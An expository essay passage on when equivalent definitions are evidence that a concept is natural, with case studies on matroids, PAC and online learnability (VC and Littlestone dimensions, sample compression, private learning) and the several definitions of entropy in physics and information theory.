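Several of these descriptions already appear in Whitney's *On the Abstract Properties of Linear Dependence* (1935), so their agreement doesn't show that different people arrived at the same concept separately. But Takeo Nakasawa published his own axioms in Tokyo the same year. He started from a type of product of vectors that is zero exactly when the vectors are dependent (Hales 2026, *Simple matroids and Alfred North Whitehead's theory of dimension (1906)*). He connected his theory with Whitney's in 1936. He published only four papers,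 and most mathematicians didn't hear of him for decades.

Hales also found a precursor in the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who in 1906 wrote a theory of dimension for the geometry of space, with his own terms for closure, rank and independent sets. His theory is wider than Whitney's because it allows a set of two objects to have a dimension greater than two. For example, two lines that neither meet nor run parallel span all of three-dimensional space. In a matroid, the rank of a set never exceeds its size. Hales proves that Whitehead's axioms describe exactly the matroids in which every pair of elements is independent, provided the axioms are extended to any finite number of dimensions, restricted to finite sets and made to exclude cases like the two lines.

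There is no evidence that Whitehead influenced Whitney, although both were at Harvard and Whitehead lived two floors above George Birkhoff, who was Garrett's father and Whitney's doctoral supervisor. But Whitney, Nakasawa and Whitehead all knew the algebra of vectors, so their work was probably less independent than it appears from their separate papers.

### When a short-sighted method works

Suppose each element has a value, and we want the independent set with the highest total. The greedy method goes through the elements from the most valuable to the least, and adds each one to the set unless that would make the set dependent. Oxley describes matroids as precisely the structures for which this method works. More exactly, for a collection of sets that satisfies Whitney's first two axioms, the greedy method finds a best set for every choice of non-negative values if and only if the third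 axiom also holds.

In the near miss, let *c* be worth 3 and let *a* and *b* be worth 2 each. The greedy method takes *c* and can add nothing more, so its total is 3, although {*a*, *b*} is worth 4. We can choose values that make the greedy method fail whenever the third axiom fails. Suppose Y has *k* elements, X has *k* + 1, and no element of X outside Y can be added to Y. Let each element of Y be worth *k* + 2, each element of X outside Y be worth *k* + 1, and every other element be worth 0. The greedy method takes all of Y and gets a total of *k*(*k* + 2), while X is worth at least (*k* + 1)², which is greater by 1.

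We now assume the third axiom and compare the greedy set with any rival set, listing the elements of each from most to least valuable. If the rival's third element were worth more than the greedy set's third, the axiom would let us add one of the rival's first three elements to the greedy set's first two. That element would be worth more than the greedy set's third, so the greedy method would have chosen it instead. The same argument works at every position, so the rival's element is never worth more than the greedy set's.

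Someone who had never heard of vectors could have arrived at matroids by asking which problems a greedy algorithm can solve, a question Whitney was not trying to answer. This is better evidence that matroids are a natural concept than another system of axioms would be.

### Cheap equivalences and useful ones

One objection is that we can axiomatize any structure in endlessly many ways. We could define a matroid by its dependent sets, or by the complements of its independent sets, or by adding a redundant fourth axiom to Whitney's three. Even a hundred definitions of this kind would not be convincing evidence that the concept is right.

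The difficulty of proving an equivalence is only a rough guide to whether it is informative. Oxley leaves the proof for circuits as an exercise, but the equivalence is still useful because it is natural to think about networks in terms of circuits and vectors in terms of bases. A theorem that someone finds by thinking about one then applies to the other.

Even a mechanical rewording can lead to a new concept. If we replace each basis of a matroid with the elements it leaves out, we get the bases of another matroid, called its dual. For the triangle, the new bases are {*c*}, {*b*} and {*a*}, and the dual comes from two points joined by three parallel edges. If we can draw a network on paper without crossings, its dual matroid comes from a second network, with a point in each region of the first. Other networks have no such second network, but they still have dual matroids.

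So we can't always tell from a definition's wording whether it is a mere trick. Tappenden makes this point in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* with the Legendre symbol, which is defined for a whole number and an odd prime. The symbol is 0 if the prime divides the number. Otherwise, it is 1 if the number leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by the prime, and −1 if it doesn't. For example, squares that aren't multiples of 7 leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so for that prime the symbol of 2 is 1 and the symbol of 3 is −1.

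The Legendre symbol of a product is always the product of the symbols, and the symbol later turned out to be a special case of a function in a much more general theory. Tappenden concludes that the symbol is natural, although its definition looks like three cases packed together to shorten a formula. He also concludes that whether it is natural is a mathematical question with a substantial answer. He adds that it is easy to invent general theories that have a given theorem as a special case, and that most are completely uninteresting.

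### Diversity in set theory

Set theorists have turned this kind of reasoning into a rule of thumb for judging concepts, which Maddy calls "diversity". Their standard example is the weakly compact cardinals, whose definitions come from three facts about the smallest infinity, the number of whole numbers:

- If we colour every pair of whole numbers red or blue, some infinite set of them has all its pairs in one colour.
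- A tree with infinitely many levels, each of them finite, has an infinite path.
- If every finite part of a list of first-order sentences can be true together, so can the whole list.

We can turn each fact into a property of a larger cardinal κ by replacing "infinite" with "of size κ" and "finite" with "smaller than κ", and in the third fact also allowing infinitely long sentences. The three properties pick out the same cardinals, as long as we add to the tree property the requirement that κ is inaccessible, meaning roughly that we can't build up to it from smaller cardinals.

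The agreement depends on details, as it did for random sequences. In Fontanella's definition of the third property, the sentences may use at most κ different symbols. Removing that limit gives the strongly compact cardinals, and *Cardinals of the $P_\kappa(\lambda)$-filter games* (2025) describes the gap between the two notions as quite large.

Kanamori and Magidor thought some agreements are more informative than others. In a passage Chen quotes, they called the equivalences for zero-sharp "much deeper than the confluence seen at weak compactness." Zero-sharp is a set of whole numbers that exists only if Gödel's constructible universe leaves out a great deal. One statement equivalent to its existence is about who can win certain infinite games, and another is about ways of mapping the constructible universe into itself. These two statements have less in common than the three weak compactness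 properties, which all generalize facts about whole numbers.

None of this shows that weakly compact cardinals exist, because the definitions would be equivalent even if nothing satisfied them. The usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't prove that these cardinals exist. Set theorists who believe in them need a separate argument, such as that it would be strange if the smallest infinity were the only one with these properties.

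### Infinite matroids

Tappenden describes two definitions of a prime number that, like the two definitions of an equilateral triangle, stop being equivalent in a larger setting. At school, a prime is a number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. An equivalent definition for whole numbers is a number greater than 1 that divides a product only if it divides one of the factors. But if we also allow numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are integers, then 6 is (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 divides this product but neither factor, even though it can't be broken down further. Number theorists kept the word "prime" for the second definition because the most important facts about primes depend on it.

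The descriptions of a matroid are no longer equivalent when the set is infinite. The simplest approach is to leave Whitney's axioms unchanged, which *Nearly Finitary Matroids* (2019) calls unsatisfactory. For example, suppose we call a set of whole numbers independent if it is finite. All three axioms hold, but there are no bases, because we can always add another number to a finite set and it will still be finite. There are no circuits either, because an infinite set stays infinite when we remove a number. Having no circuits would imply that every set is independent, while having no bases would imply that none is.

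To define infinite matroids, mathematicians usually added an axiom that an infinite set is independent if all its finite subsets are. This restores bases and circuits but breaks duality. The dual of *n* parallel edges is a cycle of *n* edges, so the dual of infinitely many should be an infinite cycle. A cycle must be dependent, but every finite subset of this one is independent, so the axiom makes the whole cycle independent too.

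In 1966 Richard Rado asked for a theory of infinite matroids with duality. Several people proposed one, usually by concentrating on a single aspect of finite matroids, and many came to believe that no theory could keep all the aspects. In *Axioms for infinite matroids* (2010), Bruhn, Diestel and colleagues settled the question with five equivalent systems of axioms, for independent sets, bases, circuits, closure and rank. Their third axiom for independent sets requires, without comparing sizes, only that if X is a basis and Y is an independent set that is not a basis, some element of X outside Y can be added to Y and leave it independent. They also require that, within any subset of the ground set, every independent set extends to a maximal one.

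Rank needed the biggest change. Pendavingh (2010), in *Relative rank axioms for infinite matroids*, compares two matroids on the integers. In the first, every set is independent. In the second, every set is independent except the set of all integers, which is therefore an infinite cycle. Ordinary rank can't distinguish them, because in both matroids the rank of a finite set is its size and the rank of an infinite set is infinity. Pendavingh instead measures how much the rank rises from a set to a larger set containing it. Adding 0 to the set of all other integers raises the rank by 1 in the first matroid but doesn't change it in the second.

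Like Bernstein and Vazirani when they repaired the quantum Turing machine, Bruhn and colleagues knew what agreement they wanted. But they had little freedom in choosing what to describe, because Oxley had already proved that any theory with duality and the other usual operations must describe certain structures that Denis Higgs had proposed.

The new matroids also appeared in work on other problems. In a ladder that is infinite in one direction, the first rung and the two rails form an infinite cycle if we treat the rails as meeting at infinity. Graph theorists had studied such cycles for topological reasons. These cycles turned out to be the circuits of the dual of a long-known matroid, which had no dual under the older axiom.

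### Nothing to get wrong

Whitney's axioms would be too broad as a formalization of independence among vectors. Peter Vámos described a matroid with eight elements that no set of vectors matches, whatever number system the coordinates come from. The axioms would also be too broad for networks. In one matroid with four elements, any two elements are independent and any three are dependent, but no network has four edges with this property.

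Ackermann's function was a reason to reject the primitive recursive functions as a definition of computability, but nobody gave up Whitney's definition because of Vámos's matroid, since there was hardly any earlier idea of a matroid for it to contradict. Kreisel's worry about a systematic error therefore hardly applies here. The agreement of the definitions is evidence that matroids are a natural concept to study, not that they capture an earlier idea correctly. Mathematicians call the matroids that come from vectors "representable", and determining which matroids are representable has become a research problem.

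## Learnability: equivalences that hold for some problems and fail for others

Learning from examples, unlike matroids, was a familiar idea long before anyone defined it mathematically. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined it for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email is spam.

In Valiant's setting, a concept class is a set of rules, each of which labels every possible item yes or no. One rule is the true one. The learner sees items drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution and labeled by the true rule. It knows neither the rule nor the distribution, and must produce a predictor for new items. The class is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if, for all positive ε and δ, some number of examples is enough to make the predictor wrong on at most a fraction ε of new items, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must be enough for every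 rule in the class and every distribution.

A threshold rule on a line, for example, labels every number from some point *c* upwards as yes. A learner can put its own threshold at the smallest number labelled yes, so that it errs only on numbers between *c* and that threshold. Those numbers can have a total probability above 1 per cent only if every example missed a stretch just above *c* that has a probability of at least 1 per cent. With 500 examples, the chance of that is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, whatever the distribution.

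### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had already found the quantity that determines which classes are PAC learnable, in work on probability published in 1971. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". For upright rectangles in the plane, which label the points inside them "yes", it is 4. The class cannot shatter five points, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest also contains the fifth.

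For yes-or-no classification, the following are equivalent, apart from some technical conditions:

- The class is PAC learnable.
- Its VC dimension is finite.
- It has uniform convergence: in a large enough sample, the error rate of every rule in the class is probably close to its true error rate, for all the rules at once.

If the dimension is infinite, then for any *m* the class shatters some set of 2*m* points. Suppose the distribution is uniform over them. After *m* examples, the learner has seen at most half the points. The labels of the others could be anything, so it can only guess them, and for some rule it will be wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. If the dimension is a finite number *d*, the class can label *m* points in at most (*m* + 1)ᵈ ways. For 1,000 points and *d* = 4, that is about 10¹², compared with 10³⁰¹ possible labellings, so it is much less likely that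 some bad rule fits the sample by luck.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Norbert Sauer, and Saharon Shelah independently found bounds of this kind around 1970. Vapnik and Chervonenkis were working on probability, Sauer on combinatorics, and Shelah on model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures satisfy a set of axioms. None of them was trying to match Valiant's definition, which didn't exist yet. In 1992, Michael Laskowski pointed out that NIP, one of the properties Shelah used to classify mathematical theories, amounts to finite VC dimension. These independent discoveries are good evidence that the VC dimension is a natural concept, though Shelah's interest in it had nothing to do with learning.

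### Keeping four examples out of ten thousand

In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proposed treating learning as compression. Suppose each point in a sample is labelled yes if it lies inside some axis-aligned rectangle and no otherwise. We keep only the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of the points labelled yes. Someone who receives these four points can label the whole original sample correctly by drawing the smallest such rectangle around them. A sample compression scheme of size *k* for a class of rules does the same for every sample that a rule in the class could have labelled, keeping at most *k* examples and sometimes a few extra bits.

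Compression makes learning possible because there are few ways to choose a small subset. We can choose four of 10,000 examples in about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways. If the rectangle drawn from a particular four is wrong about more than 1 per cent of all points, the chance that it is right about the other 9,996 examples is below 10⁻⁴³. So the chance that at least one choice of four gives such a misleading rectangle is below 10⁻²⁸.

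Littlestone and Warmuth also asked the converse: whether every class of finite VC dimension *d* has a compression scheme whose size depends only on *d*. Thirty years later, Moran and Yehudayoff proved in *Proper PAC learning is compressing* that a size of 2^O(*d*), which is at most exponential in *d*, is enough. Their scheme starts from predictors trained on a few examples each. A theorem from game theory guarantees a mixture of these predictors in which most are right about any given point of the sample. A short list drawn from the mixture then gets every point right by majority vote, and the scheme keeps only the examples needed to train the predictors on the list. The list may have to be exponentially long in *d*.

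Floyd and Warmuth (1995) asked in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* whether a size proportional to *d* is always enough. Nobody has settled this, but in November 2026 *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues) reduced the bound to about *d*² log² *d*. For *d* = 20, ignoring constant factors, that is about 7,500 examples instead of a million. A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof without hints, at a cost of about $344. The new scheme uses some of the stored points only to sort the rules into groups that agree on those points. The first rule in each group, in an order fixed beforehand, then gets a vote. Li (2026) took up the conjecture in March in *Labeled Compression Schemes for Concept Classes of Finite Functions*, but Cai and colleagues and Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample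 compression schemes for VC classes*, still describe the linear bound as open.

So a class has a compression scheme exactly when it is PAC learnable, but so far the number of examples kept is known to match the VC dimension only up to a polynomial.

### Thresholds against an opponent

In online learning, items come one at a time from an opponent rather than from a distribution, and the learner has to predict each label before seeing it. Assuming one of the rules in the class is always right, the class is online learnable if some learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long the game lasts.

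Thresholds between 0 and 1 fail this test. The opponent presents 1/2 and declares the learner's prediction wrong. If the label is therefore yes, the threshold is at or below 1/2, and the opponent presents 1/4 next. If the label is no, the opponent presents 3/4. There is always another number between the largest number labelled no and the smallest labelled yes, so the opponent can make the learner wrong every time while some threshold still fits all the labels.

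We can draw the opponent's options as a tree, with an item at each branching point and one branch for each label. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which each path fits some rule in the class. It equals the number of mistakes that the best learner can't avoid. It is infinite for thresholds and also for half-planes, which have a small VC dimension.

Privacy seems unrelated to such games. A learner is differentially private if replacing any one example hardly changes the probability of any outcome. This rules out the simple method for thresholds, because it publishes the smallest number labelled yes, which may come from somebody's medical record. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) proved that any private learner of thresholds on *n* possible numbers needs a number of examples that grows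 at least in proportion to log\* *n*, the number of times one must take the logarithm of *n* to get down to 1. This grows extremely slowly (for *n* = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ it is only 5) but without limit, so nobody can learn thresholds privately on an infinite line.

The proof begins by finding a large set of numbers on which the learner's prediction for a new number depends almost entirely on how many examples lie below it. Since the learner works, its probability of answering yes must jump noticeably as the new number passes some example. Moving that example moves the jump. But privacy requires the outputs to stay nearly the same when one example changes, which is impossible if the jump could move to too many places.

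Alon and colleagues used a theorem that Shelah published in 1978 to extend the result to every class of infinite Littlestone dimension. A class of dimension *d* contains about log *d* thresholds, and a class with *k* thresholds has dimension at least about log *k*. Any class of infinite dimension therefore contains arbitrarily long runs of thresholds. In Shelah's terms, classes without such runs correspond to stable theories. In 2018, Hunter Chase and James Freitag noticed that the Littlestone dimension is the same as a rank Shelah had defined.

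Bun, Livni and Moran (2020), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, proved the converse, that every class of finite Littlestone dimension *d* has a private learner. They start with an online learner that makes at most *d* mistakes and run it on random samples. If it often makes all *d* mistakes, it must have identified the true rule by then, since otherwise an opponent could force another, and so it often gives the same answer on different samples. If it usually makes fewer, they run it on two samples and use a point where the two answers differ to force another mistake. Repeating this eventually produces an answer that keeps recurring across samples, which they call global stability. A private procedure can then report an answer that is common across many samples, because no one person's data made it common.

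### Two clusters

Other conditions turned out to be equivalent to these. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability is Stable*, studied replicable algorithms, which let a second research team repeat an analysis on new data with the same random choices and get exactly the same result, with high probability. Another version is list replicability, in which the output nearly always comes from one short list of good predictors, whatever the sample. *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) connects this with global stability: if the shortest possible list has *L* predictors, the best guaranteed chance of repeating an answer is 1/*L*. For yes-or-no classification, we now have:

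| | Finite VC dimension | Finite Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of learning | PAC | Online, and private PAC |
| Statistical property | Uniform convergence | Global stability, replicability |
| Model theory | NIP | Stable |
| Thresholds on a line | Yes | No |

As with the rival notions of randomness, each column has its own equivalent definitions, so we can't use the equivalences to decide which column defines learnability. Most people would probably say that one can learn a threshold from examples, which favours the VC column. But someone who had to answer questions chosen by an opponent, or learn from patients' records while keeping them private, would need the Littlestone column.

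The agreement in the Littlestone column is impressive because its main ideas came from work on different problems. Littlestone was counting mistakes, Shelah was classifying theories, and differential privacy came from research on databases. Global stability adds less evidence because Bun, Livni and Moran introduced it to prove the equivalence.

The Littlestone dimension *d* determines whether a private learner exists, but not how many examples it needs. Bun, Livni and Moran's upper bound on that number was doubly exponential in *d*. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) reduced it to about *d* log *d*. Several researchers had conjectured that classes of small VC dimension need far fewer examples, roughly a power of log\* *d*, as thresholds on 2ᵈ points do. *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2026) constructed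 classes of VC dimension 2 that need about *d* log *d*. Two classes with the same Littlestone dimension and small VC dimensions can therefore need very different numbers of examples to be learned privately.

The equivalences in the Littlestone column also ignore computing time. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues turn private algorithms for a wide range of statistical problems into replicable ones, with a roughly quadratic increase in the number of examples. But they describe problems that are easy to solve privately, yet that no efficient algorithm can solve replicably without breaking public-key cryptography.

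### More than two labels, and rules with gaps

All of this concerns rules that answer yes or no for every item. With infinitely many labels, learnability no longer requires uniform convergence, as an example of the kind Amit Daniely and colleagues used shows. Each rule labels the members of a club with the club's name and everyone else "none". To learn such a rule, we can answer "none" until we see a name, which identifies the club. If no name turns up in a large sample, members must be rare, and "none" is nearly always right. But if the true club is empty, the rule for a club of everyone outside the sample also fits the sample perfectly, and it is wrong about nearly everyone. A learner that picks any rule that fits may therefore fail, although the class is learnable.

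Learnability also does not guarantee a compression scheme of bounded size. In 2022 Nataly Brukhim and colleagues proved that a different dimension determines which classes are learnable for any number of labels. Chirag Pabbaraju then found a class for which that dimension is 1 but which has no compression scheme of bounded size. As Cai and colleagues describe the result, the number of examples kept must grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the sample size. When the number of labels *c* is finite, the size can depend on *c*. *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (2026) gives classes for which it must grow at least as fast as √(log *c*), although a standard generalization of the VC dimension stays at 1.

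The equivalence between online and private learnability, which is based on the Littlestone dimension, still holds under some of these changes. Jung, Kim and Tewari (2020), in *On the Equivalence between Online and Private Learnability beyond Binary Classification*, extended it from two labels to several. For predicting a quantity instead of a label, they proved only that private learnability implies online learnability.

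The definitions in the column are no longer all equivalent when rules may leave some items undefined. A common way to make half-spaces (half-planes in any number of dimensions) easier to learn is to leave points within a margin γ of the boundary undefined. For points on a sphere of radius 1, an online learner then makes at most 1/γ² mistakes in any number of dimensions, or 100 for a margin of 0.1. Private learning and replication with shared random choices also remain possible, and the number of examples they need doesn't depend on the dimension. But Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Half-spaces*, proved that list replicability in *d* dimensions requires a list of at least *d*/2 + 1 predictors, so no finite list is enough when the dimension is unlimited. Shelah's criterion also fails for partial rules. According to *Ramsey Theorems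 for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* (2024), some partial classes contain only a limited number of thresholds but have no private learner.

### General losses and an undecidable problem

Many learning problems call for a decision rather than a label. For example, a shop deciding how much bread to bake loses money in proportion to how far it misjudges demand. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir, Nathan Srebro and Karthik Sridharan considered problems in which the learner chooses an option and suffers some loss on each example. In such a problem, one option may be better than all the others on every example, so the learner can choose it without any data, even if the sample is badly misleading about the others. This can't happen in yes-or-no classification, because a rule that is right about an item if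 its label is yes is wrong if its label is no.

They also gave a less artificial problem. The learner picks a point *w* at a distance of at most 1 from the origin, in a space with infinitely many coordinates. Each example consists of a fair coin toss for every coordinate, and the loss is the length of the part of *w* in the coordinates that came up heads. The best choice is the origin, where the loss is always zero. But after any finite number of examples, some coordinate will have come up tails every time. The point at distance 1 along that coordinate has zero loss on the sample, though its expected loss is 1/2. A learner that only minimizes the loss on the sample may choose this point, while one that also penalizes distance from the origin succeeds. In this general setting, a problem is learnable exactly when some method that nearly minimizes the loss on the sample is stable, meaning that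 replacing one example hardly changes its average loss.

In *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), Shai Ben-David, Pavel Hrubeš, Shay Moran, Amir Yehudayoff and Amir Shpilka found a problem whose learnability the standard axioms of set theory don't settle. The problem is to choose a finite set of people that probably includes a website's next visitor. If each person is identified by a different whole number, the set can include every number up to the largest among past visitors. After *m* visitors, the chance that the next one has a larger number is at most 1/(*m* + 1).

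Now let people be the real numbers between 0 and 1, and suppose only an unknown finite set of them ever visit. The continuum hypothesis holds that no infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. If it is true, the real numbers can be ordered so that each has a numbered list of all those before it. The website takes the visitor *x* who comes last in this order among those it has seen, and finds the largest position, *k*, that any of the others has on *x*'s list. It then chooses *x* and the first *k* people on the list. This set contains every visitor seen so far, but two of them, *x* and the one at position *k*, are enough to determine it. The website can therefore learn for the same reason that compression makes learning possible.

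If there are instead infinitely many sizes of infinity between the whole numbers and the real numbers, no method works. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, and the axioms also allow infinitely many sizes in between. Therefore, no dimension defined by finite patterns, such as the VC dimension, can determine learnability for all problems of this type.

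The problem arguably lies in the definition of a learner, which allows any function from samples to answers. Nobody could carry out the website's method, because no procedure produces the ordering. But requiring learners to be computable breaks the original equivalence. In 2022 Tom Sterkenburg proved that some classes of finite VC dimension have no computable learner, even though, for each class, a computer can recognize a set of programs that compute its rules.

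### Neural networks

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks learned all the random labels, so they could fit practically any labelling of those photographs. A bound based on what they can fit is therefore useless at that sample size. But one of the networks, trained on the true labels without the usual measures against overfitting, still classified about 86 per cent of new photographs correctly.

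The networks' success is consistent with the theorem about VC dimension, because the theorem concerns the worst possible distribution and photographs of cats and lorries are a much easier case. But the theorem leaves out much of what makes the networks succeed. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that uniform convergence may be unable to explain this success, even when considering only the predictors that training produces.

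Compression has done better. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed trained language models enough to prove that they predict new text better than random guessing. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that bounds of this kind, which favour simple solutions without forbidding complicated ones, already explain much of what seems puzzling about neural networks. But these bounds use description length rather than Littlestone and Warmuth's compression schemes, so their success doesn't vindicate the equivalence with finite VC dimension.

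PAC learnability, uniform convergence and sample compression all assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so their agreement isn't evidence that this assumption is reasonable. People often use a trained network on other kinds of data, such as photographs from a different camera or questions that nobody had asked before. Online learning doesn't make this assumption, but under its definition even thresholds on a line are unlearnable.

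## Entropy: one formula, several quantities

Physicists define entropy in several ways. These definitions give the same number for a gas in equilibrium, but not always for one that is still spreading out. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, defined a measure of information using almost the same formula as one of these definitions, and he called it entropy too.

### Clausius, Boltzmann, Gibbs and Shannon

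Rudolf Clausius, who coined the word in 1865, wanted to know which changes can happen by themselves. When a small amount of heat d*Q* enters a body at absolute temperature *T*, the body's entropy rises by

d*S* = d*Q* / *T*

provided the change is reversible, meaning that a tiny change in conditions could turn it back. The total is the same along every reversible route between two states. Suppose 600 joules flow from a large body at 600 kelvin to one at 300 kelvin. The first loses 1 joule per kelvin of entropy and the second gains 2. The reverse flow would lower the total entropy, which by the second law of thermodynamics never happens in an isolated system.

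Clausius's definition doesn't mention molecules. Ludwig Boltzmann wanted to explain the second law by how molecules move. A microstate specifies the position and velocity of every molecule, while a macrostate specifies only what we would notice, such as pressure and temperature. Boltzmann's entropy is

*S* = *k* ln *W*

where *k* is a constant and *W* is the number of microstates (strictly, a volume in the space of all microstates) that look the same as the actual one. A gas tends to move to macrostates with larger *W* simply because they contain vastly more microstates.

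J. Willard Gibbs considered an imaginary collection of copies of the gas, spread over microstates with probability density ρ, and asked how the whole collection behaves. His entropy is

*S* = −*k* ∫ ρ ln ρ

It measures how widely the probability is spread. If ρ is uniform over a region of volume *W*, it equals *k* ln *W*.

Shannon asked how much one learns, on average, from the next message of a source that sends message *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. His answer, in bits, was

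*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The formula gives 2 bits for four equally likely messages. *Entropy* (Frigg and Werndl, 2011) lists conditions that only this formula satisfies, apart from the choice of unit. One condition is that the total must be the same whether we learn the message all at once or in stages. For example, three equally likely messages A, B and C give 1.585 bits. If we first learn only whether the message is C, we get 0.918 bits. Two times in three it is not C, and we need 1 more bit to tell A from B, so the total is again 1.585 bits on average.

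According to a well-known story, which Myron Tribus and Edward McIrvine told in *Scientific American* in 1971, John von Neumann suggested the name. In their version, he told Shannon that physicists already used the formula under that name, and that since nobody really knows what entropy is, Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate. But von Neumann had died in 1957, and Shannon did not confirm the story when an interviewer asked him about it in 1982. Von Neumann would have recognized the formula, because he had published a quantum version of Gibbs's in 1927. Shannon pointed out the resemblance to the physicists' formula in 1948, but Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, note that he didn't claim any connection with thermodynamics. The shared name is therefore no evidence that Shannon and Clausius were trying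 to define the same thing.

### A gas that doubles its volume

Suppose an insulated box has *N* molecules of an ideal gas in its left half and nothing in its right half. We remove the wall between the halves, and the gas fills the box. No heat enters, the gas does no work, and its temperature stays the same.

Clausius's formula applies only to reversible changes, and this expansion isn't reversible, so the entropy can change even though d*Q* is zero. To calculate the change, we have to find a reversible route between the same two states, such as letting the gas push a piston slowly while a heat bath keeps its temperature fixed. The gas then does *NkT* ln 2 of work and absorbs the same amount of heat. Dividing by *T* gives an entropy increase of *Nk* ln 2. For one mole of gas at 300 kelvin, the heat is about 1,730 joules and the entropy increase is about 5.8 joules per kelvin.

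We can calculate the change in Boltzmann's entropy without a piston. Each molecule has twice as much room and the same possible velocities as before, so *W* is 2ᴺ times as large. The entropy again rises by *k* ln 2ᴺ, or *Nk* ln 2.

Gibbs's entropy doesn't change. At the start, ρ is uniform over the microstates in which every molecule is on the left. The laws of mechanics carry each of these microstates to a later one. By Liouville's theorem, the region they occupy can change shape but not volume, so ρ has the same value as before over the same volume. The later microstates look like those of any gas that fills the box, but if we reversed every velocity, all the molecules would return to the left half. Only about one in 2ᴺ of the microstates of a full box has this property, and ρ is still zero for all the others.

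Gibbs's own remedy was coarse-graining. A drop of ink stirred into water stretches into ever finer threads, which keep the drop's total volume even though the water soon looks evenly grey. The region occupied by ρ likewise stretches into threads through the space of microstates. To coarse-grain, we divide this space into small cells and replace ρ in each cell with its average there. Once the threads fill the same fraction of every cell, about 2⁻ᴺ, the averaged density covers a volume 2ᴺ times as large as the original region, and the formula gives the missing *Nk* ln 2.

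The averaging discards detail that the mechanics preserved, so one can ask whether the increase is real. At any given time, small enough cells would show almost no increase. Richard Tolman tried in 1938 to prove that coarse-grained entropy rises. He started with a density already uniform in each cell and used the fact that averaging never lowers the entropy. Goldstein and colleagues object that this shows only that the entropy never falls below its starting value, not that it rises from one later time to the next. They do find it plausible that the entropy tends to rise if the motion mixes the microstates well.

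Shannon's measure can give either answer. If we knew every molecule was on the left and now don't know which side each is on, we have lost one bit per molecule, which comes to *Nk* ln 2 if we count each bit as *k* ln 2. But someone who could calculate exactly how ρ changes would have lost no information.

### How far the agreement goes

For a gas in equilibrium, Boltzmann's and Gibbs's entropies agree almost exactly. More than 99.99 per cent of the microstates with a given energy look like equilibrium, so counting only those gives nearly the same entropy as counting them all. This agreement is weak evidence that either definition is right, because Gibbs probably took his formula from an earlier one of Boltzmann's, as Goldstein and colleagues suggest.

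Clausius's entropy is much more independent, because one can measure it with a thermometer and a calorimeter without believing in molecules. Its agreement with a count of microstates is informative in the same way as the agreement among Perrin's values for Avogadro's number. The match is easiest to prove for ideal gases. Frigg and Werndl call it an open question whether one of Boltzmann's formulas, which uses only the distribution of single molecules, also gives the thermodynamic entropy when molecules attract or repel one another. Goldstein and colleagues reply that this formula was always a special case for weakly interacting gases, and that *k* ln *W* is the general definition.

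Away from equilibrium, even Clausius's and Boltzmann's entropies can differ. In *Negative specific heats*, Bogers, Khodabandehlou and Maes (2025) study a molecule with three energy levels, in contact with a heat bath, while an outside source repeatedly reverses the order of the levels at random. In a cold bath, the molecule is slow to cross the barriers between levels, so a reversal often leaves it stuck in the highest one. Warming the bath slightly helps it get back down, and it can then release extra heat instead of absorbing it. The two entropies are connected in equilibrium because the heat a body absorbs determines how its distribution over energy levels changes, but that relation doesn't hold in this model.

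### Temperatures below zero

In 1951 Edward Purcell and Robert Pound reported that they had given the atomic nuclei in a crystal a negative absolute temperature. In thermodynamics, 1/*T* is the rate at which entropy rises with energy, so *T* is negative if adding energy lowers the entropy. This can happen when there is a limit to how much energy a system can hold. Consider four spins, each of which has energy 0 or ε:

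| Energy | Arrangements with exactly this energy | Arrangements with at most this energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ε | 4 | 5 |
| 2ε | 6 | 11 |
| 3ε | 4 | 15 |
| 4ε | 1 | 16 |

Boltzmann's entropy is *k* times the logarithm of the middle column. It falls once more than half the spins have energy ε, so the temperature is then negative. Gibbs also considered using the last column, which never falls, so the temperature would never be negative. Physicists call this quantity "Gibbs entropy" as well, although it isn't −*k* ∫ ρ ln ρ. For a large gas the choice makes no practical difference, because the number of states grows so steeply with energy that nearly all the states up to a given energy lie just below it.

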